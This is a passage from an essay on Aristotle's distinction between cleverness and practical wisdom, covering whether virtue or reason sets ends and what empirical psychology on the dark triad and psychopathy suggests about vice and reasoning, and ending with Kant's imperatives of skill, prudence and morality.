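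The parallel is inexact because natural courage and kindness already tend towards something good, while cleverness has no such tendency. But both pairs consist of an ability or tendency that can go wrong and a finished state that cannot. Cleverness becomes practical wisdom only with the help of full virtue, and natural virtue becomes full virtue only with the help of practical wisdom. Aristotle therefore thinks Socrates was right that nobody has the virtues without practical wisdom, but wrong to say that the virtues simply are kinds of knowledge.

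If practical wisdom and virtue of character each require the other, it is not obvious how anyone could acquire either. Aristotle answers that people become just by doing just acts, much as they learn an instrument by playing it. Drefcinski stresses that this happens gradually. He points out that, for Aristotle, people can be more or less just or brave, so a practically wise person may be further along in courage than in temperance.

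Drefcinski defends Aristotle's claim that whoever has practical wisdom has all the virtues. Peter Geach called this claim "odious and preposterous", because a man can obviously be brave and also a glutton. Philippa Foot and Alasdair MacIntyre object that virtues can serve wicked ends, as the courage of the soldiers who scale the walls for the sake of a silver mine seems to do. Aristotle can reply that theirs is natural courage, which he agrees people can have without the other virtues. He thinks people can't have full courage without them, because deciding what to do usually involves several virtues at once, so a general who is brave but unjust will misjudge what he should be brave for.

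If goodness comes in degrees, practical wisdom is easier to attain, but the conclusion of chapter 12 is weaker. A person's grasp of the end presumably comes in degrees too. A greedy man who loves his children may judge very well how to bring them up but very badly what to do with other people's pensions, so it would be misleading to say that he simply has or lacks practical wisdom.

### Carrying out a decision

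Aristotle brings up cleverness while answering a puzzle about what practical wisdom is for. The puzzle is that good people already do what is right, and everyone else could take a wise person's advice, just as people who want to be healthy go to a doctor instead of studying medicine. Most interpreters find his answer in chapter 13, where he says that full virtue requires practical wisdom. Piñeros Glasscock finds another answer in the passage on cleverness. He takes cleverness to be the power to carry out a decision well, and argues that practical wisdom includes both making decisions and carrying them out.

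His example is a woman whose brother has been out of work for months and is too proud to accept help. After weeks of thought, she decides to offer him money. Her decision doesn't settle whether to raise the matter at once, what words to avoid, or what to do if he takes offense. She talks to him briefly at home, sees that it is going badly, and invites him out to lunch. Someone else told to "offer your brother money" might do so and ruin everything.

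Piñeros Glasscock sees that this cannot be the whole answer, because a surgeon also needs skill to carry out the decision to remove an appendix. He thinks the difference is that an operation can succeed whatever the surgeon's reasons, whereas acting generously depends on what guides the action. He compares a man speaking Spanish in a bar with someone at the next table who copies the sounds perfectly but is not speaking Spanish, because he doesn't know any. Similarly, if the just general wrote out orders for every contingency and the mercenary followed them to the letter, the captives would go free, but the mercenary would not have acted justly.

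This reading gives Aristotle a good answer to the puzzle, but it depends heavily on one phrase, at 1144a20–22, about things that people do for the sake of a decision. Piñeros Glasscock knows of no other place where Aristotle speaks of acting for the sake of a decision, and some scholars think that "decision" here just means the decision's goal. Piñeros Glasscock also restricts cleverness to carrying things out, which is hard to reconcile with chapter 9, where the clever bad man gets what he wants by calculating. It seems safer to say that cleverness covers both finding the means and using them.

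Aristotle also says that clever people can be weak-willed. This seems odd if cleverness is skill in carrying out decisions, since weak-willed people fail to carry out theirs. Piñeros Glasscock replies that a man may decide not to sleep with someone else's wife, abandon the decision, and then arrange the affair with great skill.

### Which claim Aristotle makes

Aristotle accepts the separability claim about cleverness. Good and bad people can be equally able to achieve their aims, and he never says that vice makes anyone less able to do so. He rejects the claim about practical wisdom because he holds that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

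Aristotle also holds a strict but narrow version of the dependence claim. Wickedness always damages a person's view of the end, but it doesn't damage their grasp of geometry or, apparently, their skill with means. The encyclopedia entry on his ethics attributes the fault of clever people with worthless ends to the training of their passions, not to any impairment of their capacity to reason. This is right about the cause, but on Aristotle's account the result is a false belief about how to live, so he would say that the accountant was mistaken as well as wicked. The mistake would be in his starting point, that luxury is best whatever it takes to get it, and checking every later step of his reasoning would not reveal it.

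It is less clear whether Aristotle also accepts the inclusion claim. He calls practical wisdom the virtue of one of the reasoning parts of the soul, which suggests that a merely clever person falls short *as a reasoner*. But he also says that virtue makes the target right and practical wisdom makes us do what leads to it, and scholars disagree about how large a role this leaves for reason. If character alone supplies the end, then the accountant reasoned as well as anyone could, and his only fault was in his character.

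## Does practical wisdom set ends or only find means?

Several of Aristotle's remarks suggest that reason plays no part in setting ends. In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (1112b11–16), he says that we deliberate about what promotes ends and not about the ends themselves. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade. Each takes the end as settled and works out how to reach it. In Book 6, chapter 12 (1144a7–9), he says that virtue makes the target right and practical wisdom makes us do what leads to it. He repeats this in chapter 13 (1145a5–6), and in Book 7 he says that virtue, not reason, teaches the starting points of action.

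Aristotle's remark in Book 6, chapter 9 (1142b31–33) seems to conflict with these. He says that good deliberation is correctness about what promotes the end, "of which" practical wisdom is a true conception. The Greek allows "which" to refer either to the end, in which case practical wisdom grasps ends, or to what promotes the end. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, cites the remark as evidence that discovering the end is partly an intellectual problem. Hämäläinen, in *Aristotle on the Cognition of Value*, prefers the second reading because he thinks chapters 12 and 13 leave the end to something other than practical wisdom. He prefers it even though he believes people need reason to discern good ends, so the remark is weak evidence for either side.

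De Sousa (2024), in *Practical Reason and its role in determining the ends of action*, distinguishes several senses of "end". A soldier might conclude that he should hold his ground to save someone's life, and then run away because he is afraid. Saving a life was the end he settled on, but it did not move him to act. He may also have started deliberating with a different end, such as winning the battle. Scholars mainly dispute where people get the ends they start deliberating from. The German scholar Adolf Trendelenburg made this question central in the 1850s, when he argued that intellect sets the end and practical wisdom finds the means.

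### Character supplies the end

Julius Walter replied to Trendelenburg in the 1870s that Aristotle gives reason no such power. William Fortenbaugh later took a similar view, and Jessica Moss has revived it in *Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (2011) and a 2012 book. On this reading, people get their ends from their characters, which are formed by upbringing and habit, and reason works out how to act on those ends. Its great advantage is that it takes Aristotle literally when he says that virtue makes the target right. It also explains why he thinks it so important that children learn early to enjoy and dislike the right things.

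Moss has to explain how a trained character can identify a good end without reasoning. According to Hämäläinen, Moss's answer is *phantasia*, a capacity for appearances and mental images that humans share with many other animals. A girl whose parents have taught her to enjoy sharing remembers it as pleasant, so when she imagines sharing again, it appears good to her. Reason may only need to bring this appearance under the concept "good" so that she can deliberate from it. Similarly, someone who has learned what a rose is can recognise one by its shape, colour and smell without thinking "this is a rose" every time.

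Hämäläinen points out that almost anyone can recognise a rose, whereas Aristotle says that finding the right thing to do is neither easy nor for everyone. The objection is not decisive, because telling good wine from bad is also difficult, and people learn it more by tasting than by argument. A more serious problem is that Aristotle says full virtue *involves* right reason and does not merely agree with it. A trained liking for the right things might agree with reason without involving it.

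People with imperfect characters are another difficulty for the view that virtue sets ends. In 1903, Richard Loening argued that weak-willed people are the best evidence against this view, because they lack virtue of character but know what they ought to aim at, so they must have learned it some other way. De Sousa reports Moss's answer that weak-willed people have good enough characters to respond to arguments about the good life, or to admire virtuous people, and so come to hold correct beliefs about the goal. This answer keeps a role for character, but it concedes that a person can get the right end partly from an argument.

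### Reason grasps the end

D. J. Allan, John Cooper, Terence Irwin and John McDowell all give reason a larger part, though they disagree about what it does. Much of the case for their view rests on what Aristotle calls wish, or *boulēsis*, the desire for something because one thinks it good. A man may have an appetite for cake because it is pleasant and also wish to be healthy because he thinks health is good. Wiggins stresses that we wish for something because we think it good, rather than thinking it good because we wish for it. If so, a person must judge an end of this sort to be good before having it, even if they do not deliberate about it.

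Allan interprets Aristotle along these lines. Cooper goes further and holds that a kind of intellectual intuition grasps the ultimate end. De Sousa takes Cooper to mean that reason can find the right end, and motivate someone to pursue it, even if they have never learned to like it. Hämäläinen cites some support for intuition in Book 6, chapter 11, where Aristotle says that intellect grasps both the first principles and the last things in deliberation. But de Sousa thinks Walter showed in detail why Trendelenburg's version of this idea fails as a reading of Aristotle. Intuition also does little to settle disagreements. The embezzling accountant might say he simply sees that luxury is best, and appealing to a better intuition does not yet give him a reason to doubt his own.

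McDowell doesn't posit a separate intuition of the ultimate end. He thinks having the right end takes more than having good concerns, because a person also has to know which concern to act on in a given situation. A woman who values both honesty and kindness still has to see which matters more when a dying friend asks whether his novel was any good. According to de Sousa, McDowell thinks we can describe this ability equally well as a state of desire or as a capacity for knowledge. David Charles similarly holds that, for Aristotle, seeing something in the relevant way as the good thing to do *just is* wanting to do it.

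If McDowell and Charles are right, it is a mistake to assume that only reason or only character supplies the end. They could also answer the objection that someone might know all about justice but not care about it, since she would not see just acts as good in the relevant way. But the self-controlled man is still a difficulty, because he presumably sees less than the brave man, and it isn't obvious what he misses.

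Aristotle's statement that virtue makes the target right seems to count against the view that reason helps set ends. Piñeros Glasscock notes in *Reason in Action in Aristotle* that most scholars who hold this view concede that the statement is awkward for them, but he finds a good reply in a parallel sentence a few lines later, where Aristotle says that virtue makes the *decision* right (1144a20). Aristotle cannot mean that virtue does this alone, because a decision results from deliberation, and he later says that no decision is right without practical wisdom. So he need not mean that virtue alone makes the target right either. This removes an obstacle to giving reason a role in setting ends, but it does not tell us what the role is.

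De Sousa argues that reason is enough for someone to aim at a fine end, such as saving a comrade, but that only a fully virtuous person can aim at it for its own sake. Virtue makes the target right in this fuller sense. This would explain how weak-willed people can have good aims, and it fits the claim that they still lack something virtuous people have.

### Making a vague end definite

Wiggins argues that Aristotle's claim that we deliberate only about means still allows reasoning about ends. The Greek phrase translated as "means" is literally "things towards the end". Wiggins says it covers both causes of an end, such as a drug that relieves pain, and parts of what the end consists in. If deliberation includes finding such parts, people can deliberate about what their ends consist in. Irwin also thinks practical reason reaches ends in this way.

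Suppose a father wants to be a good parent to his ten-year-old daughter, who wants to quit her swimming club. Knowing how to persuade children will not help him yet, because he doesn't know what to persuade her to do. Part of being a good parent might be teaching her to persevere, or letting her find out for herself what she enjoys. He remembers that his own mother made him keep playing the piano, which he resented at fifteen but was grateful for by thirty. He asks his daughter what is wrong and learns that she likes swimming but dreads racing alone. Three other girls are relying on her promise to swim a relay with them in May. He decides that being a good parent to her now means making sure she keeps that promise, and then letting her choose whether to continue.

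Only at this point can he look for means in the ordinary sense, such as asking the coach to excuse her from individual races. Helping her to keep the promise is part of being a good parent, not something that causes him to become one later, in the way that a drug causes pain to stop. He has had the same end throughout, but at first it was too vague to act on. He could also have made it definite in the wrong way, by deciding that a good parent is one whose daughter wins medals. He would then have misunderstood his end, however skilfully he pursued the medals.

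Wiggins's best textual argument concerns Aristotle's remark in Book 3 that people's choices reveal their characters better than their actions do. This would be odd if choosing only meant finding efficient means, since a good person and a bad one may be equally efficient. It makes sense if choices express different views of what the human end consists in, so that a self-indulgent man's choices reveal his character by revealing his misconception of that end.

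Other philosophers have defended reasoning about ends without tying it so closely to Aristotle's text. Aurel Kolnai had already argued in the early 1960s that deliberation *is* of ends. Henry Richardson later developed specification into a general theory. On his account, people make an end more definite by adding details such as when, how and towards whom they will pursue it, and then check the result against their other ends. The father does this when he considers his daughter's age and what he thinks she owes her teammates.

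Aristotle might not have called this deliberation, however. Cammack (2013) argues in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends* that if "things towards the end" include what counts as the end, then "deliberating about the end" has no meaning left. Aristotle would have had no reason to distinguish the two, yet he does so in several works. Some scholars suggest he means only that nobody deliberates about an end while working out how to reach it, since a doctor, for example, must at some point have decided to become one. Cammack replies that Aristotle also insists that deliberation has to stop somewhere.

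She also notes that when Aristotle investigates what happiness is, he says he is considering, examining or defining it, but never deliberating about it. He reserves "deliberate" for practical matters that are in our power. In her view, he thinks ends are not in our power, because nature gives human beings happiness as their end and the art of medicine has healing as its end. A doctor can refuse to treat a patient, but he can't choose a different end for medicine.

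Wiggins could answer the objection about the distinction. The father takes being a good parent for granted and settles on keeping the promise, so his end still differs from what is towards it. Cammack's evidence about vocabulary is harder to dismiss, and makes it less likely that Aristotle thought of the inquiry into happiness as deliberation. But she thinks deliberation is only one kind of reasoning, and that Aristotle leaves apprehending ends to intellect, so she does not conclude that ends are beyond reason. She and Wiggins therefore disagree much more about what to call thinking about ends than about whether the intellect does it. Richardson, whom de Sousa quotes, called the quarrel over whether deliberation concerns only means "the most useless of the perennial controversies" about practical intellect in Aristotle.

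### How close Aristotle is to Hume

If a habituated character supplies the end and reason merely serves it, then Aristotle's view of reason is close to Hume's, and practical wisdom differs from cleverness mainly in serving a good character. Some differences would remain. For Hume, a passion cannot be mistaken, but on Moss's account an end *appears* good to someone, and appearances can be false. Luxury at the pensioners' expense might appear good to the accountant the way sweet things taste bitter to a sick man. He would be mistaken, but not in his reasoning. Walter's version also gives reason more influence than Hume does. As de Sousa explains it, a man may want something bad, deliberate, and refrain because he has formed a different conception of what to aim at. If he does this often enough, he may change the character that gave him the bad end. Hume thinks only a contrary passion could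 have held him back.

If reason grasps ends or makes them definite, some thinking about ends is an exercise of intellect, and the accountant may have reasoned badly about his own ends. This would support the inclusion claim. But specifying ends gives that claim weaker support than it may seem, because bad people, such as the general who wanted silver, can also specify their ends shrewdly. If the accountant starts from the end of living in luxury, specifying it will only help him choose between luxuries, such as a yacht or a vineyard.

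Specification can expose an error only if the accountant starts from a wider end, such as living well, and has wrongly concluded that it consists in luxury. Aristotle does think that people start there, since he says that nearly everyone calls the highest good happiness but that people disagree about what it is. But Aristotle again needs his argument that happiness consists in virtuous activity, this time to show that the accountant has specified it wrongly, because the accountant could have thought carefully about what living well consists in and still have chosen the yacht.

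Piñeros Glasscock thinks that comparing Aristotle with Hume in this way is a mistake. Hume and his opponents disagree about whether reason can find ends as well as means, but Piñeros Glasscock says they both assume that reason directly affects only the mind, and affects the world indirectly, through beliefs and desires. Aristotle's basic division is between living and non-living things, rather than between the mental and the worldly, and he counts actions among the activities of living things, along with perceiving and calculating. On this view, when a clockmaker repairs a watch, the repair is itself an exercise of reason and not just the result of earlier reasoning. Piñeros Glasscock points out that when Aristotle returns to the division of labour at 1145a5–6, he says that practical wisdom makes us *do* the things towards the end, which is more than finding them.

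This is a good objection to the idea that practical wisdom must find either means or ends. It does not remove the difficulty about the accountant, because forging an invoice exercises reason as much as mending a watch does. We can still ask whether someone who forges superbly for the sake of luxury is using his reason badly. On Piñeros Glasscock's own account, virtue and practical wisdom together set a good person's aims. A naturally kind person wants to help, but she needs to grasp the circumstances before she has a definite and virtuous aim to act on. Virtue in the full sense therefore already involves some reasoning, and if Aristotle thought this, he could not have attributed the accountant's fault to character alone.

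## Does vice damage perception and reasoning?

If full virtue involves some reasoning, someone who lacks full virtue must be missing something as a reasoner. How much this handicaps them depends on what they are missing. Vice might keep people from recognizing the true end, keep them from noticing morally important features of particular situations, or make them worse at reasoning about anything.

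Suppose greed keeps the embezzling accountant from seeing what is worth living for. He can still empty the pension fund just as efficiently. If greed also stops him from seeing a pensioner's poverty as a reason to leave her money alone, he will have fewer scruples, but that won't make him worse at stealing. He becomes less likely to get away with it only if greed damages his reasoning in general, for example by making him underestimate risks or forget what nearly went wrong last time. So someone can believe that vice blinds people to good ends and to moral reasons without believing that it makes them less capable of getting what they want.

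### Blindness to ends and to situations

Aristotle claims that vice damages a person's perception of ends. In Book 6, chapter 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (1140b11–20), he explains the Greek word for temperance, *sōphrosynē*, as a name for what preserves practical wisdom. Someone corrupted by pleasure or pain, he says, no longer sees the end for which he should choose everything else. Aristotle's argument in chapter 12 that practical wisdom requires goodness rests on the same point (1144a34–36). There he compares the capacity that becomes practical wisdom to an eye that does not develop fully without virtue. But a clever villain, like the bad but smart men in Plato's *Republic*, apparently sees well enough to achieve his own ends.

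John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) is more concerned with what people notice in particular situations. Suppose a new employee laughs a moment late at a joke about his accent. A kind colleague notices and changes the subject. On McDowell's account, she has perceived that the situation requires something of her, and because she reliably gets such things right, her kindness is a form of knowledge. He doubts that anyone could write this knowledge down as a set of rules, because mechanically following even a carefully written code of kindness would sooner or later lead to an action that a kind person could see was wrong.

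McDowell also says what the self-controlled man misses when he longs to run away but stays. He thinks that once a brave man sees that he must stay, the danger no longer counts for him as a reason to leave, not even an outweighed one. McDowell calls such a reason *silenced*. The self-controlled man still feels its pull because his desire clouds his view of the situation. This is an attractive description of courage, but if the only sign of a clouded view is that the man is tempted, the theory has the same weakness as Socrates' claim that wrongdoers are ignorant, since no case could count against it.

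Suppose the office also has a bully, who noticed the late laugh before anyone else and tells another joke about accents. He fully understands how the new man feels. McDowell can say that the bully does not see the discomfort as a reason to stop, but he can hurt people without seeing that. A confidence trickster may even have to be unusually observant. Moral blindness is therefore a practical handicap only if vice makes people miss the facts as well as their moral importance.

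Perhaps vice often does damage perception and reasoning. In *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits*, Miao, Humphrey and colleagues (2018) combined earlier studies of emotional intelligence, roughly the ability to recognise and manage emotions, and Machiavellianism, a cold readiness to manipulate other people. They found a correlation of −.29, on a scale where 0 means that two traits are unrelated and −1 means that one always falls as the other rises. On average, people who are keen to manipulate others seem to be somewhat worse at dealing with emotions. But with a correlation of that size, many manipulative people could still be observant, and emotional intelligence includes managing one's own feelings as well as noticing other people's.

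### Contented and conflicted villains

Aristotle gives two descriptions of vicious people that are hard to reconcile. In Book 7, chapter 8, the self-indulgent man stands by his choices and regrets nothing, whereas the weak-willed man regrets what he does. Aristotle compares vice to a chronic disease such as dropsy, and weakness of will to epilepsy, which comes in fits. He also says that vicious people do not notice their vice. But in Book 9, chapter 4, bad people are full of regret. They choose harmful pleasures over things they believe to be good. They seek company because they remember dreadful things when they are alone, and some who have committed terrible crimes come to hate life and kill themselves.

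A reviewer in Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2025) calls these the "principled" and the "conflicted" vicious agent. The reviewer reports that some philosophers dismiss Aristotle's view as incoherent, while others try to make all the evidence fit one picture or the other.

One way to reconcile the two chapters is to say that they are about different people. The Greek word for "bad" in Book 9 is broad, and Aristotle mentions the weak-willed there as an example. But the criminals who hate their lives sound much worse than weak-willed. Another possibility is that the principled man does have regrets, but not about his principles. If he lives for whatever he wants, and his wants change, what he chose at forty may spoil what he wants at sixty. The accountant might come to want his children's respect and wish he had never stolen, without doubting that a man should live for what he wants. This fits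 most of Book 9, but not Aristotle's remark that bad people have an appetite for one thing and wish for another. He thinks people wish for what they believe to be good, so the remark suggests that bad people can see something better than what they are doing.

According to the reviewer, the dispute matters because it affects how deep a challenge vice poses to virtue, since a conflicted villain is a failed version of a good person, while a principled one has an outlook of his own. The two would presumably also differ in capability. A conflicted man will tend to drop plans halfway and undo what he has done, whatever his plans are. Nothing in Book 7 suggests that the principled man has this trouble, and he is the one who resembles the accountant, who worked steadily on a single scheme for two years.

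### Can a vicious person reason without a mistake?

Candace Vogler, in *Reasonably Vicious*, argues that such a man need not make any mistake in practical reasoning. She starts from the idea that a person has a reason to do something when it serves one of his ends, either as a means or as part of it. She also follows Thomas Aquinas in holding that an action can attract someone by being useful, pleasant or fitting. Wrongdoers want things of these kinds too. Luxury is pleasant and money is useful, so the accountant is not pursuing evil for its own sake. If theft is a good way to get what he wants, he has a reason to steal. He would be making a mistake if he chose means that did not serve his end, or let a small pleasure ruin a larger plan, but being wicked does not force him to do either.

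Aquinas himself thought that sin is always contrary to reason. Vogler replies that his argument for this depends on his theology. She thinks that without the theology, his theory provides no systematic and uncontroversial way to show that wrongdoing must be irrational.

The best Aristotelian reply is probably to compare action with belief. Suppose a man is convinced that his neighbours are poisoning the water supply, and reasons faultlessly that he should drink only from sealed bottles. His thinking has still gone wrong, because reasoning about what is so aims at truth and he has reached a falsehood. In Book 6, chapter 2, Aristotle gives practical thinking a similar aim, truth in agreement with right desire. On this view, the accountant's false starting point spoils all his practical thinking, however valid the later steps. His reasoning got him the money but failed in its aim, because it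 did not lead him to act well.

Vogler can object that this relies on an account of acting well that the accountant rejects. It does, but the man with the bottles also rejects the suggestion that his neighbours are harmless. Her argument makes it very doubtful that anyone can refute a villain from premises he already holds, but it does not show that those premises are true. An account of the human good can be controversial and still be right. The dispute is over whether the accountant is unreasonable, and he is no worse at stealing whoever wins it.

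### Intelligence and the dark traits

Whether vice makes people worse at reasoning in general is an empirical question. Psychologists rarely measure vice in Aristotle's sense, but they have often studied the "dark triad" of personality traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism (a sense of superiority and a wish to dominate) and psychopathy (superficial charm, a lack of empathy and remorse, and impulsive, antisocial behaviour).

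*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples, with 10,313 participants, to test two rival hypotheses. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that intelligent people are more likely to have dark traits, perhaps because they suffer fewer consequences when they treat others badly. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that people manipulate others to make up for a lack of intelligence. The data supported neither, since the traits' average correlations with intelligence were between −.05 and .03.

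O'Boyle and colleagues left out prisoners and psychiatric patients. Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell (2018), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems*, say this may have biased the result, because one of the most popular measures of psychopathy was designed specifically for prisoners. When they included such samples, they found a correlation of −.07 between psychopathy and intelligence. Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, found almost the same correlation, −.075, in 34,253 participants. He also found correlations close to zero between intelligence and both Machiavellianism and narcissism, although from far fewer people.

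A correlation of −.07 is very small. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so it implies that people two standard deviations above average in psychopathy will have an IQ of about 98 on average. If both traits follow a bell curve, roughly 16 in every thousand such people will have an IQ above 130, compared with 23 in every thousand in the whole population. People who are high in both traits are therefore a little rarer than they would be if the traits were unrelated, but there are still many of them.

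Even this small effect may not apply to careful schemers. Michels found that the impulsive and criminal side of psychopathy accounts for the negative correlation, while charm, grandiosity and manipulativeness are unrelated to intelligence. *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (2019), the published version of the analysis by Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues, reports a positive correlation for the interpersonal traits and a negative one for emotional coldness.

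A few results point to a stronger connection. Michels pooled the original data from seven studies, covering 966 people, and found a correlation of −.32, although within most of the studies it was only around −.1. He suggests that each study may have covered too narrow a range of people to reveal the full effect, but on balance he trusts the much larger analysis more. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes tests of reasoning and personality, found correlations with IQ of −.20 for narcissism and −.24 for sadism among 701 people. For Machiavellianism, the trait closest to the accountant's, the correlation was −.02.

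These findings all count against the idea that bad character seriously damages reasoning in general, but they have no bearing on whether vice hides the true end. Aristotle might well have predicted them, since he thought that pleasure and pain don't distort people's judgements about triangles, and intelligence tests consist largely of problems like that.

### Planning and learning from punishment

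Morgan and Lilienfeld (2000), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Relation Between Antisocial Behavior and Neuropsychological Measures*, combined 39 studies that tested executive function, which covers abilities such as planning and restraining impulses. Across 4,589 participants, antisocial groups scored .62 standard deviations lower than comparison groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 73 per cent of the comparison group did better than the average antisocial participant.

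This effect is much larger than any of the main ones for intelligence, but it does not show that vice makes people plan badly. People who plan badly are probably more likely to commit crimes on impulse and to get caught, and researchers find many of their antisocial participants through courts and prisons. For psychopathy, part of the connection is also true by definition, because the standard checklist counts impulsiveness and a lack of long-term planning as symptoms.

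Researchers have also studied how well psychopathic people learn from punishment. In *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders*, De Brito, Viding and colleagues (2013) gave a passive-avoidance task to 17 violent offenders with psychopathy, 28 violent offenders who had antisocial personality disorder without psychopathy, and 21 men with no criminal record. Eight numbers appeared on a screen in each of ten rounds. Responding to four of them won points and responding to the other four lost points, so the men had to learn by trial and error when to respond and when to hold back.

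De Brito and colleagues conclude that the offenders failed to learn from punishment, but the difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .06), and the offenders with psychopathy did no worse than the others. A second task gives clearer evidence of poor reasoning. The men saw ten boxes, some red and some blue, and had to guess the colour of the box that hid a token. The offenders made poorer choices even though they thought for longer. The three groups had similar IQs, so general intelligence does not explain the poorer choices.

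In *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, Smith and Lilienfeld (2015) combined 94 samples, totalling 7,340 participants, from a wider range of tasks that require people to adjust a response they are already set on making. Psychopathy correlated at .20 with poor performance, but there were signs that researchers had tended not to publish null results. An early experiment by Joseph Newman and David Kosson (1986) suggests a possible reason for the poor performance. Psychopathic prisoners made more errors than other prisoners when the task involved both rewards and punishments, but not when it involved only punishments. Apparently, they could learn from punishment but overlooked it when they were pursuing a reward.

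It is less clear that this happens outside prison. In *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019) tested two groups of students, one of 43 and one of 55. Those with more psychopathic traits performed as well as the rest, although a statistical model of their choices suggested that, when losses were at stake, they learned less from better-than-expected outcomes.

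These experiments are the best support for the view that bad character goes with worse reasoning in general. A man who overlooks warnings while chasing a reward will do worse at most things, including fraud. But the effect is moderate, and a common cause might make someone both callous and careless without the callousness itself impairing his reasoning. At most, the evidence supports a mild form of the dependence claim that allows exceptions.

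### Do psychopaths know what is wrong?

Other research bears on moral perception. Children as young as three think that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong even with the teacher's permission. In 1995 James Blair reported that psychopathic offenders did not draw this distinction reliably. Oddly, they tended to treat even rules like the one against talking in class as binding regardless of permission. Blair's explanation was that the prisoners wanted to seem reformed.

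Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (2012), removed this incentive. They gave 109 offenders a list of transgressions and told them exactly half were wrong regardless of the rules, so that nobody could look good by condemning everything. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the list, but their IQs did. The researchers conclude that there is not enough evidence to say psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

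Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that the new instructions changed the question. The offenders now had to say only what most people think is wrong, not what they themselves thought was wrong. An anthropologist can do the same for a society whose morality she rejects. Levy notes that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in performance, and that offenders who scored high on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did do worse. In his view, psychopaths may have learned which acts people call wrong without believing that those acts are wrong.

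Levy's objection is good, and it helps to separate moral blindness from incapacity. If he is right, a psychopath may miss something that McDowell's kind colleague sees. But a manipulator only needs to predict what other people will find outrageous, and the offenders could do that about as well as their intelligence allowed.

Studies of moral dilemmas also find only slight differences. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. In studies that asked people to rank the reasons for a decision, psychopathy had a correlation of .10 with less developed moral reasoning. In studies that asked whether to sacrifice one person to save several, it had a correlation of .16 with willingness to sacrifice the one. Marshall and colleagues counted this as the unusual answer, but many philosophers think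 it is correct, so the .16 may not measure a defect.

There is some evidence that the main difference is in what people are willing to do. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013), 102 students responded to such dilemmas. Psychopathic traits predicted whether they said they *would* sacrifice someone, but not whether they thought it acceptable. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment that asked some participants for their own verdicts and others for society's. It suggests that people high in psychopathy differ in both their personal standards and their grasp of what society considers right.

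Jeanette Kennett and Heidi Maibom both think that psychopaths have defects of practical reason as well as empathy, but they disagree about how severe the defects are. Kennett, in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), compares psychopaths with autistic people, many of whom find it hard to tell what others are feeling but care a great deal about doing the right thing, and work out what that is by explicit reasoning. She infers that a lack of empathy cannot be the psychopath's whole problem. On her account, psychopaths also lack a concern for reasons as such, which would also explain why they so often neglect their own futures. She and Cordelia Fine have argued that psychopaths do not understand morality well enough to be criminally responsible. Maibom, in *The Mad, the Bad, and the Psychopath* (2008), denies that their defects are severe enough to prevent them from understanding morality,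 and thinks they are bad rather than insane.

The small effects in the dilemma studies fit Maibom's reading better, since a deep failure to understand morality ought to be easier to detect. Kennett could answer, as Levy does, that a test of what people say about right and wrong does not measure whether they care about reasons. If she is right, psychopaths should also be worse at pursuing their own ends, and the punishment experiments give this some support. But it would not follow that the accountant has the same weakness, since he takes great care over reasons that concern his own future and ignores only those that come from other people's needs.

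## Kant on skill, prudence and morality

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant divides the principles of practical reason into rules of skill, counsels of prudence and commands of morality. In his view, someone who plans carefully for his own future but ignores other people's needs follows some of these principles and breaks another. The embezzling accountant follows rules of skill when he forges invoices, and perhaps counsels of prudence when he provides for his old age, but he disobeys the command of morality. Kant thinks this command also comes from reason, so he holds, unlike Hume, that people can act against reason without making any mistake about facts or means.

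### Hypothetical and categorical imperatives

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant uses "imperative" for a principle about what someone ought to do but might not. Human beings need imperatives because they often see what would be good and do something else. God does not need them, since a perfectly good will has no contrary inclinations to overcome.

A hypothetical imperative presents an action as a means to something else that a person wills or might will. "If you want to catch the nine o'clock train, you ought to leave now" has no force for someone who decides to stay at home. Kant says we can always escape such an imperative by giving up the aim. A categorical imperative presents an action as necessary in itself, whatever the person's aims.

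An imperative's wording does not always show which kind it is. "You ought not to make lying promises" sounds categorical, but someone might mean only that liars lose their credit when people find them out, which would make it advice for anyone who cares about credit. Kant adds that no example can prove that anyone has ever acted on a categorical imperative alone, because a secret fear of disgrace might always have played a part.

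Kant thinks there is only one basic categorical imperative. Because such a command depends on no particular end, it can only require people to act on principles fit to be laws for everyone, not to bring about a particular result. So he says people should act only on maxims, or personal principles of action, that they could also will as universal laws. One of his examples is a man in financial trouble who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he never will. If everyone in trouble did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the man could not get his loan.

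The accountant's maxim is similar. He can rob the fund only because employers trust bookkeepers, and they would stop trusting them if every bookkeeper who could steal safely did. His plan contains no contradiction, since he can rely on other bookkeepers to be honest. On Kant's account, he is at fault for exempting himself from a practice that he needs others to keep up.

### The physician and the poisoner

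Rules of skill are hypothetical imperatives that state how to achieve any end someone might have. There are as many rules as there are possible ends, and every science supplies some. Kant's examples are a physician's rules for making a patient healthy and a poisoner's rules for killing him with certainty. He says they are "to this extent of equal worth" because each serves its purpose perfectly, whether or not that purpose is good.

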